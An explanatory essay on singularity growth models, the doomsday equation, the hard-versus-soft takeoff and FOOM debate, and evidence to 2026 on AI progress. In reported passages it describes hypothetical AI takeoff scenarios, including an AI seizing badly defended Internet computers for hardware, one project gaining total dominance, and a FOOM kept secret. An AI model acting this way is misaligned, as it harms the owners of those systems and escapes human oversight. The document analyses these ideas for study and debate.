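Only the curve for φ = 1.1 ever becomes infinite, but after forty years it is still within about 3% of the curve for φ = 1. Few historical data sets are accurate enough to tell the two apart.

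The double exponential never becomes infinite, but it stays far above the φ = 1.1 curve until an immeasurably short time before year 500. By year 261 it has passed 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. So we can infer very little about how fast a formula grows from the fact that it stays finite.

### The halving argument

The simplest way to get an infinite value is the halving argument from Yudkowsky's letter, in which computers do the research and each doubling of their speed takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the total time in years, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, never exceeds four, because each doubling takes half the time left before the four-year mark.

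After n doublings, the speed is 2^n times the original and 4/2^n years remain. Their product is always four, so the speed after t years is 4/(4 − t). This is the hyperbolic curve with φ = 2 and g = 0.25. The infinity comes from the assumption that research speeds up exactly in proportion to the computers that do it.

Hanson challenged that assumption on the Extropians' mailing list on 18 September 1998. He quoted Yudkowsky's version of the argument, which he considered the most coherent case he had seen for explosive growth, and asked what the doubling time was supposed to depend on. If it depended on the thinking power of all humanity, it should have fallen sharply as the population tripled after 1930, but it had not. If it depended only on work on computer hardware, it should have fallen in proportion to the number of researchers. Hanson didn't think it had, though he asked whether anyone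 had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers the next year would halve the doubling time.

Yudkowsky replied within hours that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified an infinite series of doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as human researchers. He still expected very fast progress, for other reasons. Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. He expected computers to take over more of the work, but he saw no reason why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". In the equation, explosive growth would require φ to be above 1.

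Hanson's evidence counts against φ = 2, but any φ above 1 is enough to reach infinity in finite time. With φ = 1.1, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before. The semiconductor industry gives a rough idea of what φ might be, because each doubling of research effort there came with about five doublings of chip performance. Suppose that doubling research effort, R, doubles the rate of progress, but that the work becomes twice as hard with every five doublings of performance, x. Then x' = g·x·R/x^0.2. If chips did all the research, R would grow in proportion to x, and the equation would become x' = g·x^1.8, which means φ would be 1.8.

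The exponent for cognitive work alone would probably be lower. But the calculation shows that the formula could still reach infinity even if Hanson is right about the halving.

### Moravec's models and Kurzweil's doubt

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached the same boundary by trying out equations. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) used W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and chose units that remove the constants. He first assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so V = e^W. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, then W = t and V = e^t, which is an ordinary Moore's law.

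If computers do all the research, dW/dt = V, and the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero. Speed increases very slowly at first and then reaches what Moravec called "a glorious singularity" at t = 0. In his most realistic version, people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution, V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), follows Moore's law for a long time but also becomes infinite at t = 0.

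Moravec then decided that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". Some discoveries multiply each other's benefits, as when a better algorithm runs on a better circuit, but others make earlier discoveries obsolete. He tried weaker links between knowledge and speed and was surprised by how little difference they made. There was still a singularity when V was e^√W, or even only W², but not when V was equal to W.

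Moravec could not solve the cases in between until four years later, when *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed that any exponent above 1 gives a singularity. The singularity moves further into the future as the exponent approaches 1, but "never actually goes away".

In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said it was hard to justify an exponent above 1 on theoretical grounds. He used the example of the Internet, whose value to each user grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of users, n. Its total value therefore grows as n log n, which is faster than n but slower than any power of n above 1.

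Moravec used an equation of this kind, x' = x(1 + log x). Its solution is x = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential that stays finite. But when he squared the logarithm, the solution became exp(tan t), which is infinite at t = π/2. Kurzweil's preferred formula is therefore close to formulas that reach infinity, and his example can't establish the growth of knowledge precisely enough to distinguish between them, because it is about how much users benefit from a network, which need not match how fast researchers make discoveries.

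A small change would also make Kurzweil's own model reach infinity. It stays finite because the resources devoted to computation grow independently of knowledge, W. If those resources also rose with W, even as weakly as W^0.1, knowledge would grow with an exponent of at least 1.1 and become infinite at a finite date. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because he thought infinite information unlikely, which means he judged the equation partly by its outcome.

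### Two types of growth explosion

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes two types of growth explosion. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but output remains finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil's double exponential is Type I. The halving argument, Solomonoff's model and Moravec's 1999 equations for computers that do research are all Type II.

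The economists give examples of how each type could arise. If machines make all the goods while technology improves at a constant percentage rate, each machine becomes more productive, including at building further machines. The economy's growth rate then rises with technology, which produces a Type I explosion. If machines also produce the new technology, the feedback can be strong enough for Type II.

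A Type II explosion can happen even if no single link has an exponent above 1. Sandberg describes a model in which a fixed number of researchers use existing knowledge and equipment to make discoveries, and the discoveries help the economy build more equipment. Output can become infinite if the exponents on knowledge and equipment add up to more than 1, as they do if both are 0.6. An economist who measured only one link would find diminishing returns and might wrongly conclude that the system could not explode.

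Ordinary exponential growth belongs to neither type, however fast it is. An AI satisfies Yudkowsky's condition for FOOM if each improvement leads to an average of 1.1 more. But if every round of improvements takes the same time, the AI's growth is only exponential, at about 10% a round. With one-day rounds, it would improve more than a trillion-fold in a year without a growth explosion of either type. So showing that no formula can reach infinity would not refute the claim that machines will improve themselves very quickly.

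### The doomsday equation

The best-known hyperbolic forecast was about human population. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They predicted that the population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

They began with a standard equation for animal populations, in which crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. They suggested that the opposite could be true of people, who communicate and can therefore act together against nature. A larger population might cooperate better and so grow at a higher percentage rate. They tested this idea on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, and their best fit was

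N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the year. This curve solves the growth equation with φ of about 2.01. The time in which the population doubles is always about half the time that remains before the final date, so someone in 1960 should have expected a doubling in 34 years. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

The date was less precise than the title of von Foerster's paper suggests. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way and that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Cohen calls the exact day a joke, although the paper's figure of 2026.87 does fall in the middle of November.

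The economist Michael Kremer later gave a reason why population might follow such a curve. In his 1993 model, as Sandberg summarises it, population grows until each person has only enough to live on. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, because a larger population has more inventors. Better technology feeds more people, so the population grows at a rate proportional to its square, which means φ = 2. Solomonoff's equation for the number of AI researchers has the same squared term.

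Accounts differ on when population stopped following the curve. Sandberg says it has not fitted since 1970. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993. Stuart Umpleby's website lists a 1987 *Science* article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

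These accounts are compatible, because the growth rate fell below the formula's prediction about twenty years before the population did. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were about 3 billion. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that growth peaked in the 1960s. The rate was then about 2% a year, but the formula required it to keep rising, from 1.7% in 1970 to 3% in 1994. The real growth rate fell below the required rate during the 1970s, but because the population had been above the formula's figure, it didn't fall below it until the 1990s.

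After that the gap widened quickly. For 13 November 2025, the formula gives 179 billion people. According to Meanwhile's *Globe*, a website that displays World Bank data, the world had 8.22 billion people in 2025, growing by 0.9% a year. That implies about 8.3 billion when the final date passed in November 2026. Even if we move that date later by the full margin of error, five and a half years, and change nothing else, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026.

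Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper, which ends by asking for a way to hold the population steady. The three researchers calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The rate is now slightly below half, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

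TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads von Foerster's paper as tongue-in-cheek and thinks he expected limits on population to develop. The paper warns, however, that a control mechanism would be extraordinarily difficult to establish. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern (2026), who went through von Foerster's papers, does not think they fully show what he intended. He notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician and always kept up the performance in public.

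In Kremer's terms, the loop broke because people stopped turning extra output into more children, even though technology kept improving. An economy could restore that link if it could build or copy its researchers. Sandberg expects extremely rapid growth if minds become cheap to copy. His argument is about machines, so the failure of the population forecast doesn't refute it.

Growth rates can also rise over time without following a hyperbola. Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. Sandberg reports that this model fitted the data better than a hyperbolic curve. On Hanson's reading, growth can jump to a much higher rate several times without output ever becoming infinite.

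### Whether an infinity refutes the model

Many people dismiss the technological singularity as unphysical because they assume it involves an infinite quantity. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, whom Sandberg quotes, make a more careful version of this objection to the equation x' = g·x^φ for the growth of knowledge. They require that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and that, traced backwards, it reach zero only in the infinite past. The first condition rules out φ above 1, and the second rules out φ below 1, because knowledge would then start from zero on a definite date. Only φ = 1, exponential growth, satisfies both.

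This result depends on applying one equation to all of time. Sandberg sees no reason to expect a simple model of a complicated process to hold that widely. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance, but astronomers use it successfully for planets, which never get that close. Similarly, a growth model can describe the present well and fail later, when something it leaves out starts to matter. Von Foerster's formula also fails for the distant past. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe, but it fitted two thousand years of population estimates quite well.

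Impossible predictions about the distant future do not by themselves disqualify a model. Economists use exponential growth for forecasts of a few decades, although it too gives impossible results in the long run. A quantity growing at 2% a year passes the number of atoms in the observable universe in about 9,200 years. Even a civilisation that spread in all directions at the speed of light could reach only a volume proportional to the cube of the time, as Sandberg points out, and exponential growth eventually overtakes cubic growth.

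So the objection rules out the infinity but leaves open whether φ is above 1 now. Some defenders of these models treat the date at which they reach infinity as informative. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Von Foerster's case gives this only weak support. The change that came was a gradual fall in birth rates, which began more than fifty years before the forecast date, while population was growing at about 2% a year. An infinite value shows that a model must fail by a certain date, but not how early it will fail or whether anything dramatic will happen when it does.

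The failure could also come very late. Benford's remark that a resistive term can remove any singularity is correct, but the term may not slow growth until the quantity is already enormous. For example, we can add a ceiling of 1,000 to the curve with φ = 2 by writing x' = 0.02x²(1 − x/1,000). The original curve becomes infinite after 50 years. The new one never does, but it reaches 500 after about 50.2 years, and most of its growth happens within a few months, much as the original formula predicted.

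When a model fails therefore matters much more than whether it reaches infinity. On the curve with φ = 2, growth is fivefold over the first forty of the fifty years, and all further growth comes in the last ten. Even a forecast of finite growth can depend on the end of the curve, as Solomonoff's prediction of hundredfold growth did.

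## How sudden the change would be: hard takeoff, soft takeoff and FOOM

Some growth formulas reach infinity only after five hundred years, while others never reach it but would still transform the world within months. People who argue about the singularity therefore describe its speed separately, using the term "takeoff" for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff is very fast and abrupt, and a soft takeoff is slow and gradual.

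### Where "takeoff" came from

The oldest trace of the term "soft take-off" is second-hand. In his comment for the 1998 symposium on Vinge, Hanson wrote that Vinge expected rapidly accelerating progress instead of a "soft take-off" taking "about a century". He put both phrases in quotation marks but gave no source. On 17 August, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that the comments were already online, so the term is probably at least that old. Hanson's introduction to the symposium mentions that Vinge had explained his idea in "several media interviews", and one of those may be the source. It isn't the *Wired* interview with Kelly, which contains several of Hanson's other quotations but doesn't mention a takeoff.

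Vinge used both terms himself on 16 September 1998, in a message that Hanson forwarded to the Extropians' mailing list. "For planning purposes", Vinge wrote, there were three possibilities: the singularity doesn't happen or nobody can recognise it, we have a hard takeoff, or we have a soft takeoff. He defined neither kind, so he probably expected his readers to know the words already. He also ranked some scenarios from most to least probable, while calling it foolish to bet:

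1. A very hard takeoff with "fine-grained distribution".
2. No singularity, because people never get beyond present-day software engineering and fail to manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which technology makes people smarter, tied with Metaman, Gregory Stock's name for a superorganism of people and machines.

Fine-grained distribution seems to mean intelligence spread across a vast number of small, connected devices. Vinge had already imagined in his 1993 essay that if networked computers were in everything, our artifacts might seem to wake up all at once. He expected Metaman to have a very gentle takeoff, and thought intelligence amplification might develop slowly and then become explosive. He saw a "high possibility" of a hard takeoff from AI, but the scenarios he ranked don't include an ordinary AI project.

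Hanson gave up on the discussion about half an hour later, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about the speed of the change but didn't treat them as part of the concept. That was a fair description, and the new vocabulary made it easier to accept the idea of a singularity while leaving its speed open.

Yudkowsky described an abrupt takeoff on the same list that month. He wrote that a "seed AI", an AI designed to improve itself, would move through "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks" and would improve slowly only when people intervened or added computing power. Nobody had built one, so his only evidence was his own design. When asked what he based this on, if not on analogies with other growing intelligences, he answered that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work.

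In *how shall the singularity take off?*, another post to the Extropians, Jones (2001) wrote that by December 2001 the hard takeoff was "perhaps the most well-known model" of the singularity. He was responding to a remark by Yudkowsky, quoted from memory, about people "in denial of the hard-takeoff model". Jones suggested that the true growth equation might contain a term that has been zero at every growth rate seen so far. For example, a misguided AI might try to stop other AIs from developing, as some people have tried to turn back human knowledge. The result might be a soft takeoff, or several failed takeoffs before one succeeded. Jones's soft takeoff is a hard takeoff that meets resistance, unlike Vinge's Metaman, which is gentle from the start.

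In his slides for the 2005 talk, Vinge defined a soft takeoff as one in which the complete transition takes years and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. In Hanson's quotation, a soft takeoff had lasted about a century. Vinge's hard takeoff takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and has no obvious precursors. In 3:AM Magazine's *Time will tell*, an interviewer puts the same two possibilities to Vinge and allows "maybe even decades" for the soft one.

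The difference mattered to Vinge because it affects whether anyone can influence the outcome. He compared a hard takeoff to a natural disaster, with no more warning than an avalanche. It might begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the climax of an arms race. He was more hopeful about a soft takeoff and suggested aiming for one by working on intelligence amplification, since enhanced researchers might keep up with events for longer. He admitted this might not slow the transition. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, while machines designed from scratch could be less destructive. Vinge considered this a valid worry. He thought governments couldn't be stopped from doing secret military research, so he wanted much more of the work to be public.

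Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* recounts a 2008 interview in which Vinge said that if the transition took years, people's actions during it could do a lot to shape the result.

In March of the same year, Templeton proposed calling the whole event "the Takeoff", partly because people studying the subject already spoke of hard and soft takeoffs. He also liked the image of leaving the ground for a new realm "with a sudden acceleration". When a reader called the word too bland, he agreed that it might not be strong enough. "Takeoff" didn't replace "singularity", but it survived as the name for the transition to superintelligence. The image fits a hard takeoff better, since a soft one may have no sudden acceleration.

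### What FOOM meant

FOOM seems to be a sound effect rather than an acronym. On the discussion page of LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a reader asked in July 2011 what the letters stood for. Another user replied that they were shorthand for "a hard takeoff intelligence explosion".

It isn't clear who first used the word "FOOM". Yudkowsky wrote in his September 2007 essay on the three schools that the feedback loop goes FOOM, but earlier examples may survive in the archives of SL4, a mailing list where he and others discussed AI. Hanson used the word in the title of "AI Go Foom", a post of 19 November 2008 that tried to summarise Yudkowsky's position. Soon afterwards, in his essay *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky treated "hard takeoff" and "AI go FOOM" as two names for the same thing.

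Yudkowsky used FOOM for a process, but he also defined it as a level of ability, far above anything else at the time, at which an AI could quickly produce advances that would take people decades. By that definition, an AI that took ten years to get there would still have reached FOOM.

Hanson used "FOOM" differently from Yudkowsky, who applied it to a single machine. Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom", published on 22 November 2008, describes the takeoff he considered most likely, in which computer copies of human brains speed up the whole economy.

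### The 2008 debate

The two men argued about this from June to December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. They agreed on more than the debate's title suggests. Both expected very fast change eventually, as AISafety.info points out. Hanson forecast that the economy might double every month, making it about 4,000 times larger after a year. In June, he noted that neither of them had claimed a full AGI would be the next big innovation, so their forecasts did not yet conflict.

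Hanson based his forecast on the growth rates of earlier eras. Yudkowsky objected to using one figure without knowing what the next innovation would be. He could believe that the economy would double every seven years if the innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought a doubling time of a month would be far too slow for an AI that rewrote its own source code. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, meaning it covered all the innovations that might come next, and that he had never claimed they would all have the same effect. This is a reasonable way to forecast growth when its cause is unknown, but it is little help in predicting the effect of self-improving AI in particular.

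Yudkowsky argued that history speeds up most when an innovation changes the process that produces innovations. Sex changed how natural selection worked, and science changed how people thought, but neither let the human brain redesign itself the way a self-improving AI could.

Hanson called this "meta-level determinism" and tried to test it. He read the theory as implying that natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest accelerations, followed by cells, sex, writing and science. One summary of the fossil record lists five dramatic events between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, and Hanson thought perhaps two of them belonged in the second group and none in the first. Later, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised growth rates by similar amounts, although the theory seemed to imply that the arrival of humans should have mattered much more. Writing appeared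 around the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farming much.

In November, Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought of deriving predictions like these, and that growth was the wrong thing to measure. For example, if a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, it will replace the old kind. But the supply of rabbits is limited, so there will be fewer wolves even though evolution has produced a better hunter. He wanted to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones.

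Hanson had already rightly asked in June why we should expect the next such change to cause an acceleration if earlier ones had no clear connection with past accelerations. Yudkowsky's answer protects his theory from the historical record, but it also means that the record gives the theory little support. Yudkowsky also objects to Hanson's method. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky calls trading historical comparisons "reference class tennis", because there is no limit to the number of comparisons and everyone has a different one. AI may resemble farming or the first human brain, and we can't tell which from the growth figures.

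### Flatline or FOOM

*Hard Takeoff* gives Yudkowsky's fullest argument for a sudden change. He compared an AI that improves its own design to an investor who buys more bonds with the interest instead of spending it, so that the gains compound. He argued that this loop should either die out quickly or go FOOM, and that a soft takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a narrow target he called a "keyhole".

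One reader called this a false dichotomy. In Yudkowsky's equation for compound growth, dy/dt = my, m can have any value. Depending on m, the AI's ability could double every day or every century, so no line divides slow growth from fast. The exponent φ from the previous section also allows growth between a flatline and FOOM. If φ is 0.9 and growth starts at 2% a year, the quantity grows about sixfold in the first century and a thousandfold in five centuries.

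Judging by his reply to another critic, Yudkowsky probably meant that most possible speeds are far too slow or far too fast to fit a human timescale, so an AI is unlikely to land in the narrow range that people would experience as gradual. But as the critic pointed out, the AI starts on a human timescale. People do all the early work on it, possibly for many years, and for a while it will need the human economy to build its parts. Human engineers set the early speed, so it isn't drawn at random from all possible speeds.

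Yudkowsky had other reasons to expect jumps, and some of them don't require an AI to redesign itself:

- An AI might suddenly get much more hardware. In his example, an AI on a thousand processors has fifty years of improvements planned, and then takes over badly defended computers across the Internet or rents a larger cluster. He guessed that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI of middling efficiency improve ten times as fast, which would reduce the fifty years to five even before the improvements helped one another.
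- Computers may already be faster than we know how to use. A processor in 2008 ran through about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires at most about a hundred times. If researchers found the right design, thinking could speed up abruptly on machines that already existed.
- A few final changes might make a mind far more capable. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brain anatomy but very different abilities. Yudkowsky said this only "lightly" suggested a threshold, because their ancestors separated long enough ago for many small changes to add up.
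- An AI might learn to do AI theory, well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on the subject. He expected the real FOOM at about this point.

The hardware argument is the most concrete, but the size of the jump depends on how much computing power the AI can obtain and how well it can use that power. Yudkowsky granted that more hardware would do little for a stupid program. He also doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, and made only the qualitative forecast "AI go FOOM".

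### One system or a whole economy

A sudden change could happen everywhere at once, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument for one system pulling ahead. He thought we overrate groups because human brains come in only one size. We put many people on a big problem because we can't use one person with a much bigger brain, but nobody would replace one human with four chimpanzees. Similarly, a thousand scientists who read different papers and talk to each other are no match for one mind that has read everything and can connect it directly.

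This supports the claim that a better mind can beat many worse ones, but it doesn't show that only one project will have the better mind.

In 1998, Hanson had given a reason to doubt that when he suggested that progress in AI depends on many small insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. If he was right, no single laboratory is likely to have most of these insights, and each will do better by trading with others than by working alone. Yudkowsky instead expected a few big advances, and a small team could make one of those before anyone else.

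The size of a lead also depends on the speed of growth. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one six months behind the other, and neither learns from its rival. The leader is about 1.4 times as capable if ability doubles every year, and about 67 million times as capable if it doubles every week. So a fast takeoff can turn an ordinary commercial lead into complete dominance if the leader's discoveries don't leak.

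Hanson also saw a political problem with the local version. In December 2008 he told Yudkowsky that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war, even if its goals were kind. LessWrong lists several later rounds of the debate, including an in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011 and posts by Hanson in 2014 and Yudkowsky in 2017.

### Four separate questions

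The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" combine several separate questions: how long the takeoff lasts, whether ability rises continuously or in jumps, whether the change is confined to one project, and when it begins.

A continuous takeoff can be very short. In an economy that doubled every month, output could rise smoothly. Over Vinge's hundred hours it would grow by about 10%, roughly as much as the world economy now grows in three years. That wouldn't be a hard takeoff by Vinge's standard, but most people living through it would find it extremely abrupt.

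Sandberg's distinction between local and global singularities addresses the third question. Vinge's favourite scenario in 1998 was both very hard and global, because the intelligence was distributed among countless devices. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay *What I Think, If Not Why* discussed the opposite combination, a softer takeoff that was local. Hanson said that if a FOOM took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. One reply was that such a FOOM would still be local, and that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Another commenter thought that the longer a FOOM lasted, the more likely it was that a second AI would be taking off elsewhere.

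One commenter also doubted that people would recognise the danger halfway through a two-year FOOM. If growth accelerates, the AI would look unimpressive for most of that time. For example, on a hyperbolic curve that becomes infinite after two years, ability only doubles in the first year, but it reaches 24 times its starting level a month before the end.

The start of a takeoff can be given as a date or as a level of ability. Somebody in 2000 could have expected a short, smooth takeoff and still put it thirty years away. Yudkowsky tied the main part of the process to an ability, doing AI theory, though he allowed that the cascade might start earlier, in a more primitive AI. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* objected that a machine good enough to rewrite a textbook might give us "years or decades of warning", and that a takeoff with so much warning shouldn't count as hard.

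The table shows roughly where four of the main participants stood.

| | How long it lasts | Continuous or in jumps | Where it happens | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Under 100 hours if hard, years if soft | No obvious precursors if hard | Possibly across a whole network | With the first superhuman mind, which he expected between 2005 and 2030 |
| Hanson | Many doublings, each taking a month to a year | Mostly gradual, after a change to a faster growth rate | Across the economy | Probably with brain emulations; in 1998 he expected new kinds of mind within a century |
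| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Too short for people to keep up | In jumps | In one AI system | When an AI can do AI theory, or somewhat earlier |
| Kurzweil | About 16 years | Continuous, along a smooth curve | Across society, as people merge with AI | 2029 |

Kurzweil expects an AI to "do everything that any human being can do" in 2029 and the singularity to follow sixteen years later, in 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with Amodei's essay, quotes both forecasts. Vinge listed Kurzweil among the writers who expected a soft takeoff. Hanson is harder to classify because his takeoff is soft in the sense that it is spread out, but fast enough to count as hard by almost any ordinary standard.

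### "Slow" takeoffs that may come sooner

The newer pair "fast" and "slow" has caused more confusion. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano popularised "slow takeoff" in a 2018 post. He meant that the world economy would complete a doubling in four years before it first doubled in one year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI systems weaker than superintelligence would already be speeding up research and the economy. A slow takeoff could therefore reach superintelligence earlier than a fast one. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further in the future. The two were holding different things fixed. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, a slow takeoff brings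 large effects before then, but the term "slow" doesn't specify how many years from now those effects will start.

People have since suggested "smooth" and "sharp", or "continuous" and "discontinuous", but in 2025 many still used "slow" for a gradual takeoff that they expected soon. LessWrong's page *AI Takeoff*, last edited in December 2024, treats slow and soft takeoff as the same thing, lasting years or decades. The speed of takeoff is also less closely tied to self-improvement than it was. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion "very likely" despite predicting a slow takeoff, according to AISafety.info, while Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvements by human engineers may cause large enough leaps before any AI starts improving itself. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) charts the terms that writers have used since Good and finds that most were coined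 once and never reused. The few that became common include "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement" and, recently, "software intelligence explosion", but not "hard takeoff" or FOOM.

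## What the evidence to 2026 says about each claim

Sandberg warned in 2010 that historical growth data can test accelerating change but probably can't support or dispute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. If technology is already accelerating, past records should show it. The other two claims are about what happens once machines do the research or make the decisions, and in 2010 no record covered such a period. By 2026 machines were doing a noticeable part of AI research, so there is now some evidence about the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion, although it comes from inside a few companies. The evidence about the event horizon is still indirect.

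### A bend in the curve

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of his company's models and argued that it is key to understanding AI progress.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied 13 models since GPT-3.5 that OpenAI tested on its own computer code. They fitted two straight lines to the models' losses, with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

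The bend fits one half of the core claim of accelerating change, that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In January 2026, someone who judged the coming year by the previous three would have expected about a seventh of the progress that followed. But a single bend doesn't show the other half, that technological progress speeds up further progress.

The bend is evidence against the strong claim. Smooth curves are useful because they let us calculate dates, and a forecaster who extended the old line would have got the dates badly wrong. Kurzweil's double exponential allows growth to speed up over decades, but not in a single month. He could reply that a new paradigm had begun, but forecasters can't use his law to work out when the next one will start. The bend isn't evidence against his forecasts of computing power per dollar, though, because it is a bend in loss,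 which is a different quantity.

It may also have an ordinary cause. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of human research and unused computing power at once. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) supports part of this, noting that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If progress was delayed rather than accelerated, the average over the whole period is the better guide. From late 2022 to November 2026, the two fitted lines give an average fall of nearly 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate and less than a third of the new one.

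The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed how its models split text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase expresses doubt that this explains the bend. The change in text-splitting came in 2024, so it is a poor explanation for a bend in 2026.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

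Other measures bend at other times or not at all:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell about seven times faster from February 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), best model from any company | Rose about twice as fast from mid-to-late 2024, with no new break to match the one in loss |
| WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming with few attempts and no outside tools | Rose along a single straight line |

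The research organisation Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it tested, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The exception was WeirdML V2. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, about why the break in loss doesn't appear in the ECI. Under this hypothesis, models differ in how much they gain from longer answers, and this difference affects capability scores but not loss.

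A supporter of smooth curves could choose WeirdML V2 as the measure, and a supporter of sudden jumps could choose loss. Modis and Kurzweil had the same freedom in choosing their milestones. To test the strong claim fairly, a forecaster has to name the measure and publish the curve before the results come in.

### Acceleration in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, the economist William Nordhaus used the national accounts to examine whether computing and AI were about to make economic growth speed up sharply. In his model, the answer depends on how readily people and firms replace other things with computing.

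If the price of computing halves and people buy 50% more of it, they spend a quarter less on it. The fastest-improving industry then becomes a smaller part of the economy, and overall growth depends increasingly on slower-improving industries such as building and nursing. For computing to dominate the economy instead, people would have to more than double their purchases each time the price halved. Similarly, machines would have to replace workers in production so well that the owners of machines received an ever larger share of income.

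Nordhaus turned these conditions into tests, such as whether productivity growth and capital's share of income were rising. Most of the tests came out against a singularity. A few trends were moving in the direction a singularity would require, but too slowly to produce one within several decades, and he concluded that it was not near. His data end before the language models of the 2020s, so his findings are about the computers and Internet of an earlier period.

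More recent productivity figures look similar. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years and close to the US average since the Second World War. At this rate, output per hour would take about 33 years to double.

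We can use the figure to estimate the most AI could have done for the economy so far. If AI had raised output per hour by 20% in a year across industries that make up a tenth of the economy, it would have added about two percentage points to overall productivity growth. To match the figure, productivity in the rest of the economy would have to have barely grown. So either AI's effect was smaller than that, or much of it was missing from the statistics.

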